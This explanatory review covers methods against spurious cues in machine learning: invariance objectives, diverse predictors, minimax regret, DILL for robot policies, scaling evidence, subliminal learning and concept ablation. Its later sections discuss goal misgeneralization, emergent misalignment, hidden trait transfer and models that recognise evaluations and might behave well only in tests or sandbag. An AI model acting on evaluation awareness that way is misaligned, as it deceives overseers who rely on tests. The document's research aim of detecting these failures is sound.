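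Liu and colleagues chose such settings with a validation set in which every example had a group label, such as the background behind each bird. When they chose the settings for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. In a task of recognising blond hair, where hair colour correlated with gender, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. The method needs few of these labels (119 validation pictures were enough for Waterbirds), but the researchers acknowledge that someone still has to be aware of the spurious correlation. An engineer who can't see a camera pattern couldn't make such a validation set unless they suspected the camera.

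*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses a first model to create the missing environments. The method sorts the training examples into two groups so that the first model's predictions are as inconsistent between the groups as possible, then applies IRM or a similar method to the groups. If the first model relies on colour, the ideal split puts the digits whose colour gives the right answer in one group and the rest in the other. Colour is then 100% reliable in one group and 0% reliable in the other, which is a much clearer signal than a change from 90% to 80%. On the coloured digits, this method scored 68.4% in the test, slightly more than the 65.5% for IRM with the real environment labels.

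The same step does harm if the first model has learned the right feature. The software then sorts the digits by whether their shape gives the right answer, which makes shape appear unstable, and IRM discards it. Creager and colleagues showed this by flipping fewer than 10% of the labels, so that shape predicted the label better than colour did. Ordinary training then worked well, and environment inference failed. An engineer would have to know beforehand whether the first model was relying on a spurious cue, which is what they wanted the software to find out.

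### What the data cannot settle

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this difficulty extends beyond one method. Their argument uses the pooled digits, where shape and colour both predict the label correctly in 63.75% of examples. Only shape does so in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

Two processes produce exactly these numbers. In the first, shape determines the label with 75% reliability everywhere, and colour follows the label with 80% reliability in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label with 85% reliability everywhere, and shape follows the label with 80% reliability in one environment and 70% in the other. The intended feature is shape in the first process and colour in the second. Someone with only the pooled examples can't tell which process produced them, however many there are.

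Lin and colleagues also built the second dataset and trained networks on both. In each test, the unstable feature matched the right answer only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is the stable feature | Colour is the stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
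| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Environment inference did well on the usual version because its built-in assumption, that the more predictive feature is the spurious one, happened to be true there. Only IRM worked on both versions, and it had information the other methods lacked.

Here, shape and colour disagree on about a third of the training examples. If a cue and the goal agree on every example, environment labels don't help either. Two policies that give the same actions for every training recording have the same loss in every environment, the same variance of losses and the same derivatives, so any objective that depends only on those actions must score them equally. Training will still end with one of the two policies, perhaps because it is simpler for the network to represent, but nothing in the data ensures that the simpler policy is the intended one. CoinRun had this problem when the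 coin was always at the end of the level, and the factory's two cameras have it too.

Lin and colleagues next asked what additional information would be enough. Their method uses an auxiliary variable, Z, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. One part of the software uses Z to divide the examples into environments in which the network's current features look as unstable as possible. The network then learns to rely on features that remain stable. This works under two main conditions, where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer Y:

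H(Y | intended features, division) = H(Y | intended features)

H(Y | spurious feature) − H(Y | spurious feature, division) ≥ C > 0

The first condition is that once you know the intended features, no division based on Z adds information about the answer. The second is that for every spurious feature, at least one division based on Z shows a change in how well that feature predicts the answer.

For the mug recordings, Z could be the date. The second condition would hold for the camera pattern if the factory had used its cameras differently on different days. A file name such as "left_017" would break the first condition, because it contains the answer. Lin and colleagues prove that, given some further assumptions, the two conditions are sufficient. They also prove that both are necessary, because breaking the first can make the method drop an intended feature and breaking the second can make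 it keep a spurious one. The proofs cover models that select features from a list or combine features linearly, but not general neural networks.

In one experiment, networks had to recognise smiling faces in photographs where smiling correlated with gender. Instead of gender labels, the researchers gave their method other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one annotation, accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With four it was 63.5%, and with seven it was 67.3%. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. The method could therefore improve on ordinary training without gender labels, but it needed enough annotations related to gender.

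### How often these objectives beat ordinary training

The coloured digits favour IRM because its inventors designed them to have one stable feature and one unstable one. Results on other data are less impressive. Creager and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who both helped invent IRM. The two researchers tested the methods on a range of image classification tasks and chose the settings for each method carefully and fairly. Neither IRM nor the other invariance methods consistently beat ordinary training.

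Choosing the settings is a large part of the problem. As with compression, an engineer can't judge λ by results on pictures in which the cue still predicts the answer. IRM scored only 70.8% on the coloured digits' training environments, well below ordinary training, so the penalty would look harmful. Creager and colleagues say their own results are optimistic because they reused settings that earlier researchers had chosen using data in which the cue had changed.

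IRM can also fail on simple variations of its own test. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each kind of digit two colours, in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a greyscale version "worked perfectly". This would be expected if no two kinds of digit shared a colour, because colour would then identify the digit equally well in both environments.

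*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature. Lin and colleagues' IRM network scored 84.7% on such a dataset, so the failure must depend on details such as the loss, the network or the amount of noise.

Lin and colleagues' test on house prices is closer to a practical problem. They trained models on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on newer ones. With each decade as an environment, IRM had a slightly lower average error than ordinary training (0.446 compared with 0.476) but a slightly higher error in the worst test period (0.682 compared with 0.670). Environment inference had about twice the error of ordinary training on both measures. Lin and colleagues' own method, which used the year of construction as its auxiliary variable, had the lowest error, 0.334 on average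 and 0.482 in the worst period.

In another test, models trained outside Africa had to identify types of land cover in Africa from satellite data. Environment inference scored 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. These objectives can help considerably, but it is hard to know beforehand whether they will, and the wrong one can make a model much worse.

### Choosing between predictors that disagree

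If the training data fit several rules equally well, software can learn more than one of them and leave the choice to a person. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes an algorithm called D-BAT that first trains an ordinary model, h₁. It then trains a second model, h₂, to minimise

loss of h₂ on the training data + α · agreement of h₁ and h₂ on new inputs

The new inputs come from outside the training distribution and don't need labels. The second model must still get the training examples right, so it has to find a different rule that also fits them.

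Suppose the original twenty mug recordings come with some unlabelled pictures of red mugs on the right and blue mugs on the left. A first model that reaches left for red will choose the wrong side in these pictures. A second model can reduce its total loss by choosing the opposite side from the first, and using the mug's position is one way to do that while still fitting the recordings. A person can then choose between the models by looking at one picture on which they disagree and saying where the robot should reach.

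That person doesn't need to know that colour was the cue. The same would be true of the camera pattern if the unlabelled pictures included mugs on the left taken with the right-hand camera. One model would reach for the mug and the other for an empty part of the table, and the person would choose the better behaviour without ever finding out about the pattern. This makes the approach unusually well suited to cues that people cannot perceive.

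*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a similar method, DivDis, which finds different predictors in one stage and chooses between them in the next. It needs unlabelled data from the new setting and labels for a few of those examples. The paper reports that DivDis did much better than other methods on data that leave the intended rule unclear, and that its predictors often found meaningful complementary features automatically.

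But the unlabelled examples must separate the cue from the goal. If the engineer collects more pictures with the original camera on each side, the two rules agree on all of them. The disagreement term might then push the second model towards a difference unrelated to the camera.

Two predictors may also be too few. If ten spurious cues and the mug's position all fit the training data perfectly, and the software picks two of these eleven features at random, the chance that one of them is the mug's position is 2/11, or about 18%. In the other cases, the person has to choose between two wrong rules, and may not notice that both are wrong if one gives sensible actions in the examples shown. Training more predictors would help, but the person would then have more behaviours to compare.

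The D-BAT experiments used image classifiers, which can be compared with one label per picture. With a robot, the first action on which two models differ changes everything the robot sees afterwards, so a person might have to watch whole runs to compare them.

### Searching for levels that expose the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, software can often itself generate the cases that separate a proxy goal from the true goal. A proxy goal leads to nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training but not elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, which made "go to the corner" a proxy goal.

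Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in one maze out of 1,000, and finding it is worth 1 point. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. Ordinary training maximises the average, so it does very little to correct this mouse.

Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the policy gets. Minimax regret training looks for the policy π with the smallest worst case:

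minimise over π the maximum over levels θ of [best score on θ − score of π on θ]

The mouse that runs to the corner has a worst-case regret of 1, however rare it is for a maze to have the cheese elsewhere. In practice, an adversary (a program that chooses the training levels) searches for levels where the current policy has high regret. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary should keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

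An adversary that looked only for low scores could choose mazes where walls block the way to the cheese. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the mouse would learn nothing. The regret is also zero, so a regret-based adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results for scores between 0 and 1. If at most a fraction ε of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal, some policy scores within ε of the best average and still pursues the proxy goal after deployment. By contrast, a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also scores within ε of the best possible average on any mixture of the same levels. The second result assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, but a slightly modified version covers agents that can't.

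In their experiments, training on a fixed mixture of levels led to goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels separated the goals in two of the three maze tasks, and about 1% in the third. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the task with the cheese in the corner. The best combination used an adversary that could edit levels as well as select them, and an exact calculation of the best possible score. It worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to 0.001%.

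That calculation is possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. The practical alternative is to use the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. Suppose the best possible score is 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1 and still scores 1. The estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 2, so the adversary skips a level that the agent still needs to train on. In a task with keys and chests, training with the editing adversary and this estimate did worse than training on a fixed mixture.

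The method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal, but it needs a level generator that can produce levels separating that goal from the true one. If none of the original levels separated them, an adversary that could only select from those levels could not prevent the failure, but one that edited levels still could, as long as its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. Likewise, a simulator without the factory's camera patterns could never expose that cue.

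The reward must also be correct in the unusual levels. This is easy to ensure when the task is to reach cheese in a maze, but in other tasks the reward may be wrong in situations its designer never imagined. Recordings for imitation learning usually don't include rewards, so engineers can't apply this method to them directly.

### Separating the task from its appearance

Kim and colleagues developed Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL), a training objective for vision-language-action models. Software alters the viewpoint, scene appearance, camera properties or image quality in short clips of robots at work, and two encoders learn from the results. The task encoder learns to produce similar representations of one clip under different changes, while the domain encoder learns to produce similar representations of different clips under the same change. The objective also penalizes correlation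 between the two encoders' representations.

The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's description of the next few frames from the current frame and the instruction. It bases its actions on this prediction and on a description of the present. Another penalty removes information about appearance from the description of the present. The encoders are needed only in training.

Kim and colleagues ran the same kind of test as Xing and colleagues, with one group of simulated tasks seen from the left and another from the right. When they swapped the viewpoints, an ordinary policy never completed the task it was told to do. Its shortcut score, which measures how often it did the task that matched the viewpoint instead, was 0.73. With DILL, the success rate was 0.58 and the shortcut score was 0.05.

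In the most informative comparison, a policy trained on the same altered clips and also predicted the future, but it used descriptions that mixed task and appearance. It never succeeded, and its shortcut score was 0.65. The altered data were therefore not enough, and success also depended on what the policy learned to predict.

The researchers also tested simulated robots with new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise. DILL averaged 69.1%, compared with 38.2% for an ordinary policy trained on the same altered clips. Without these changes, the two scored almost the same (81.6% and 82.0%). A competing model, OpenVLA-OFT, was better than DILL with new lighting and much better with new backgrounds (93.6% compared with 70.0%), but scored only 10.4% with new camera positions.

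In a test on a real robot, the training data paired each target colour with a viewpoint. After the researchers swapped the pairs, the ordinary policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 80.2% for DILL, which showed no shortcut behaviour. A version of DILL that described only the present did about as well, at 83.3%, so predicting the future wasn't necessary for removing this shortcut. Predicting the future did seem to help a little when the researchers changed the scene in other ways.

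These results are better than the history of IRM might suggest, but DILL depends more on human choices than IRM does. People chose which changes the encoders should treat as irrelevant, as in targeted augmentation. The benefit extended somewhat beyond those changes. With shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, none of which the researchers had used to train the encoders, the real robot succeeded 82.0% of the time with DILL and 64.0% with the ordinary policy.

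In these tests, only viewpoint and colour pointed to the wrong task. Sensor noise made the pictures worse but didn't favour any particular action, so DILL's 68.7% success with noise doesn't show that it would stop a policy from following a faint camera pattern. Kim and colleagues also say that cues such as the starting position, the wording of instructions or a demonstrator's style would need their own definitions and paired examples. Timing cues would probably survive too, because the task encoder learns to treat whatever the altered copies share as part of the task.

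## Whether more capable agents use cues further from human perception

A defence that works on today's policies could fail on more capable ones that rely on different cues. It isn't obvious whether those cues would be easier or harder for people to recognise.

The argument that more capable agents use cues further from human perception is partly statistical. In the mug example, the pattern changed each pixel by 1 level, and averaging 200 pictures for each side gave a usable copy of it. The errors in such an average shrink with the square root of the number of pictures, so 20,000 pictures for each side would reveal a pattern a tenth as strong. The copy would be rough, but in pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels it would still give a signal about 7 times the noise. A system that learns from more and larger pictures should therefore be able to detect cues that a weaker one would miss.

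But a stronger network should also be better at finding the mug. A weak network might depend on the camera pattern because mugs come in too many shapes for it to recognise. A stronger one needs the pattern less, although nothing in the factory recordings prevents it from using both the pattern and the mug.

### Accuracy and human-like features

Image classifiers offer the most evidence on this question. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 of them with people. The human data came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which players highlight the parts of a picture they think identify the object. The researchers correlated the resulting human maps with each classifier's saliency map. On their scale, 100% means a classifier's maps matched the human maps as well as maps from two random halves of the players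 matched each other.

The network that best matched people, DenseNet121, scored only 38% for alignment. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt recognised the most pictures correctly (85.8%) but scored 22% for alignment, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks used more of the surroundings. For comparison, the researchers averaged all the players' maps into one blob near the middle of the picture, and only half of the networks matched people better than this blob.

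Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found a similar pattern in a larger collection of networks, 111 of which were as accurate as people. Alignment with human maps rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell. The best-aligned network had been trained to resist adversarial perturbations. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because such training discourages a network from using features that an invisible change can reverse.

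Networks also became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex once they passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Among the more accurate networks, the number of parameters, the training data and the type of network did not explain the differences in alignment, so size alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

These results are good evidence that accurate classifiers use different parts of a picture than people do, but weaker evidence that they use imperceptible cues. A saliency map shows where a network finds information but doesn't identify that information. If a network detected the camera pattern in the mug's own pixels, its map could exactly match where people look. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) also warns that saliency maps can fail basic checks.

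The decline may also be partly due to ImageNet. Its training and test pictures come from the same collection, so a network that already recognises most objects could gain further accuracy from quirks of the collection, such as the watermark on the cartons. That would make it less human-like without making it better at recognising cartons elsewhere.

The decline also does not seem to be an unavoidable result of greater accuracy. Fel and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for differences between the network's saliency map and the human one. These networks were more accurate and more closely aligned with people than the same networks trained without the penalty.

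### Human-like answers

Comparing answers instead of maps gives a more encouraging picture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) tested people and networks on 17 sets of distorted pictures, and the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy. The paper also examined whether people and networks made mistakes on the same pictures. The usual measure of this is error consistency:

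κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a network are each right 80% of the time, e is 0.68. If they are right or wrong together on 84% of pictures, κ is 0.5. In the 2021 tests, networks were still less consistent with people than people were with each other, but in some cases the gap was narrowing for networks trained on very large datasets.

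Training data can also change which visible feature a network relies on most. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A network that classified by shape in 20.5% of its shape-or-texture decisions had an error consistency with people of 0.066. Training on stylized pictures raised these figures to 81.4% and 0.195. But stylized training gave Wang and colleagues' network its new frequency shortcut for Siamese cats, and they found frequency shortcuts in a larger transformer too. A network can evidently rely more on shape and still use a cue that people would struggle to name.

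Adding a language model to an image encoder doesn't necessarily change which cues matter much. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that vision-language models make mistakes on these mixed pictures that are similar to one another's and to those of their image encoders. Robot policies built on such models may therefore rely on many of the same cues as the encoder.

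The two groups of findings are compatible, because two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) argues that accurate networks are becoming worse models of the visual cortex, but acknowledges that scale has made their behaviour more human-like in several kinds of experiment.

### Size, data and training objective

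Larger models usually train on more data, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tried to do so by testing 194 vision-language models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. One test was recognising blond hair, with gender as the misleading cue, and another was UrbanCars, which has two misleading cues. The models had no training specific to these tasks and chose the description that best matched each picture, such as "a photo of a jeep car".

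The table gives rank correlations, followed by the average change in accuracy when the researchers compared models that differed only in size.

| | ImageNet | Hair colour, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Change with size alone, in points | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

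Larger models did not reliably do better on UrbanCars when two cues were misleading at once. Of 26 comparisons, 12 showed an improvement and 13 a decline, and the results varied widely. The fall of 4.2 points therefore doesn't mean that a larger model is usually worse.

Training data made a more consistent difference. Models trained on a filtered collection of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a slightly larger unfiltered one. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, which is a little too strong because the two averages cover different models. But the same kind of model also did better when trained on larger and better-filtered collections.

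ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracy between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%.

The training objective also matters, as the penalty for departing from human maps showed. Ramos and colleagues' finding that encoders trained on unlabelled pictures were the least sensitive to image processing is still the most relevant evidence on imperceptible cues. The study of 194 models covered only cues that were visible and easy to name, so its results may not apply to camera traces.

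Larger models can help in reinforcement learning. After finding the Sonic timer cue, Song and colleagues built artificial tasks in which only the irrelevant part of the observation changed from level to level. In a linear control problem, the agent received 100 relevant numbers and 1,000 irrelevant ones. Both sets encoded the same state, but the encoding of the irrelevant set changed with each level. On a single level, an agent could control the system equally well using either set or a mixture of both.

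The drop in performance on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs, so four times as many would about double it. Adding more linear layers reduced the drop, even though a stack of linear layers can't compute anything that one layer can't. The extra layers must have changed which solution training found.

Wider and deeper networks also did better on new levels in some simulated control tasks and in CoinRun, but the benefit depended on the task and the activation function. Standard image networks with 50 and 152 layers both scored about 5.5 on CoinRun.

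Song and colleagues also removed the relevant inputs, which left memorisation as the only way to succeed. A network with 600,000 parameters could memorise 30 levels but not 50. One with 622,000 could memorise 2 but not 5, and one with 823,000 couldn't memorise 2. The larger networks had a different structure, so size may not explain the difference, and all three are tiny by current standards.

The irrelevant inputs in these tests changed between levels, so training somewhat discouraged agents from relying on them. Training would not discourage reliance on a camera pattern that points to the same side in every recording. Song and colleagues prove that, in the simplest linear version of their problem, ordinary training can't remove the irrelevant part of the solution.

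### When the skill survives

Most of these studies measure how much accuracy or reward a model loses. They don't show whether a cue leads an agent to pursue a different goal while remaining capable, as in goal misgeneralization.

A misleading cue can do more harm in a more capable agent, even if the agent follows it less often, because the agent is more likely to finish the wrong task once it starts. Suppose a weak robot follows the cue in 10% of runs and completes the wrong task in 20% of those, while a stronger robot follows it in 5% of runs and completes the wrong task in 90% of those. The weak robot then completes the wrong task in 2% of all runs, and the stronger robot in 4.5%.

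In Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, swapping viewpoints redirected π0, while the smaller SmolVLA mostly failed. This hints that cues are more likely to redirect larger agents, but the two policies differ in more than size, and viewpoint is a cue people can see. None of the experiments on scale tested whether the same is true of imperceptible cues.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Data can change what a language model favours without containing anything that people would connect with the change. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. A "teacher" model with a trait, such as a fondness for cats, generates data on an unrelated subject, and a "student" model trained on this data sometimes acquires the trait.

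*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists and never receives the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may still name the cat.

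The filter removes every mention of cats but doesn't stop the transfer. It detects content that a person would recognise as related to cats, and the information lies elsewhere. This hidden information is in the training examples, whereas the camera pattern is a cue in the robot's observations, and it affects answers even to questions that contain no numbers.

In the original experiments, the effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains. A linear model suggests why a shared starting point helps. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the teacher's trait change its weights to θ + Δ. The student learns to match the teacher's output on some input x. With squared error and a small step size η, one training step changes the student's weights by η(Δ·x)x. The product of this step with the teacher's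 change is

Δ · η(Δ·x)x = η(Δ·x)²

This product is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's trait or not at all, whatever x is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, the product can have either sign.

Later results on transfer between different models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. The student named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training and 1.2% after. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found some transfer between models, but it was much weaker than transfer within one model.

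*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many more combinations and did find transfer between different models. The researchers counted the training runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. With identical base models, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. With different architectures, it happened in 14% of runs, still far more often than chance would produce, and the median increase was 2.5 points. A shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary.

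Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained all the weights of a different and much smaller model.

The wording of the test can hide the trait completely. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student trained with an introduction that called it ChatGPT. It named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same introduction, but in 0.9% when the introduction called it Qwen, which is below the untrained model's 8.9%.

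Some of the hidden information is simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in their Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Anyone could count how often each number appears, but nobody would connect those counts with elephants.

The experiments don't show that greater capability makes the problem worse. The effect appeared in Pythia models with only 160 million parameters, so it doesn't require an advanced model. The student's preferences change, so the effect looks more like redirected skill than lost skill. Longer training also made students worse at predicting ordinary text, but the same happened to comparison students that never acquired the trait.

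### Software that looks for the cue

More capable systems might help people find cues as well as exploit them. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) describes a tool that captions the pictures a classifier gets wrong and extracts recurring words. Another model then checks whether those pictures match the words. If many of the pictures show mugs on a white tablecloth, the tool may report "white tablecloth", even if no one had thought of it.

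Captioning the classifier's mistakes works well for unnoticed cues because they already have names. With the two factory cameras, the captions would probably all describe a mug on a table, whichever camera took the picture. The tool also has nothing to caption until the classifier makes some mistakes.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes features a model might rely on, tests them in experiments and revises its explanation when the results don't fit. The researchers built 130 models with known dependencies in 18 categories, and the agent did better when it could revise its explanations. The agent also found dependencies in widely used vision models. It can test only features that it proposes and can vary in an image.

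Other methods look inside the network. Concept ablation fine-tuning starts with a direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, with length 1, the method replaces h during training with

h − (h · v)v

The model then can't use information along v at that layer during training. This doesn't require editing the training data, but someone must judge that whatever v represents is irrelevant to the task.

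One test of the method concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat this as a spurious correlation. Every training example contains insecure code written in response to a request to hide the flaws, so the examples are malicious as well as insecure. Earlier researchers found no such effect when the same code appeared as teaching material.

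Ordinary fine-tuning led to harmful answers 4.0% of the time. Concept ablation reduced this to 0.5% or 2.4%, depending on how the researchers found the directions. It also lowered the score on the coding task from 93.9% to 84.8% or 87.3%. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested the method on other models, where it reduced bias only modestly.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP, a method that finds the direction without labels. They fine-tune the model once and take the dominant direction of the change in its weights, then restart the fine-tuning and remove that direction from every training step. After three passes through the data, the model gave no harmful answers in 800 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and kept a task score of 92.3%. In another test, GRASP cut an unwanted shift towards right-wing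 answers by more than half.

The method assumes that the spurious factor is consistent across examples and changes the weights more than the task does. A faint camera pattern might not meet this condition. If the task caused the largest change, the method would remove part of that change instead. The researchers suggest inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it, so the method still depends on human judgement.

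That judgement can matter a great deal. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked internal concepts in a model that predicts whether patients will die. The model's predictions improved when the blocked concepts were related to artifacts of the records, and got worse when the same number of concepts related to mortality were blocked instead.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows how a person can supply this knowledge without changing the training set. The researchers built a version of Waterbirds in which bird type always matched background, so the labels couldn't separate the two. They then took 64 additional birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and subtracted the average activations for land from those for water. This gave them a direction for the background, and they penalized the network for letting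 that direction affect its answer. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

To make these pairs, someone had to know that the background was irrelevant. For the factory robot, an engineer could photograph the same mugs with both cameras and subtract the activations in the same way. Nobody has reported this experiment, so it is unclear whether a single direction would capture a faint trace.

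Fel and colleagues also report that software automatically identified spurious concepts in a set of chest X-rays. For subliminal learning, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identified the transferred trait without anyone knowing it beforehand. The method assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, and the researchers tested it on only one model. But both results suggest that software may eventually find cues that people wouldn't think to look for.

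### When a model can recognise a test

Even if nobody can name a cue, people can still test behaviour, for example by swapping the cameras and seeing which mug the robot picks up. This works only if the robot behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

Suppose a robot learns from recordings made in a laboratory and in people's homes. The laboratory has a calibration chart on the wall, and its demonstrators always move slowly near people, while the home demonstrators don't. The chart therefore predicts slow movement. A robot that relied on the chart would do well on a safety test in the laboratory, even if it moved too fast near people at home. This could happen without the robot having any concept of a test.

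A language model may be able to tell evaluations from real use more generally, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model with this ability could behave well only during evaluations, or deliberately do badly in them to hide what it can do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness in 12 language models using 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use.

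They asked each model several questions about whether a transcript came from an evaluation and calculated a score from the answers. The result is the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest had the highest result.

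This measures what a model can do when someone asks. It doesn't show that the model considers the question unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. But if newer models keep improving, good behaviour in a test will become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Li and colleagues found a spurious cue in the measurement itself, because the identity of the model that wrote a transcript from real use explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge scored transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Replacing up to the last nine messages with text from the judging model didn't remove the difference. The researchers recommend using transcripts from each judge's own model family for comparison where possible, and they apply a statistical correction otherwise.
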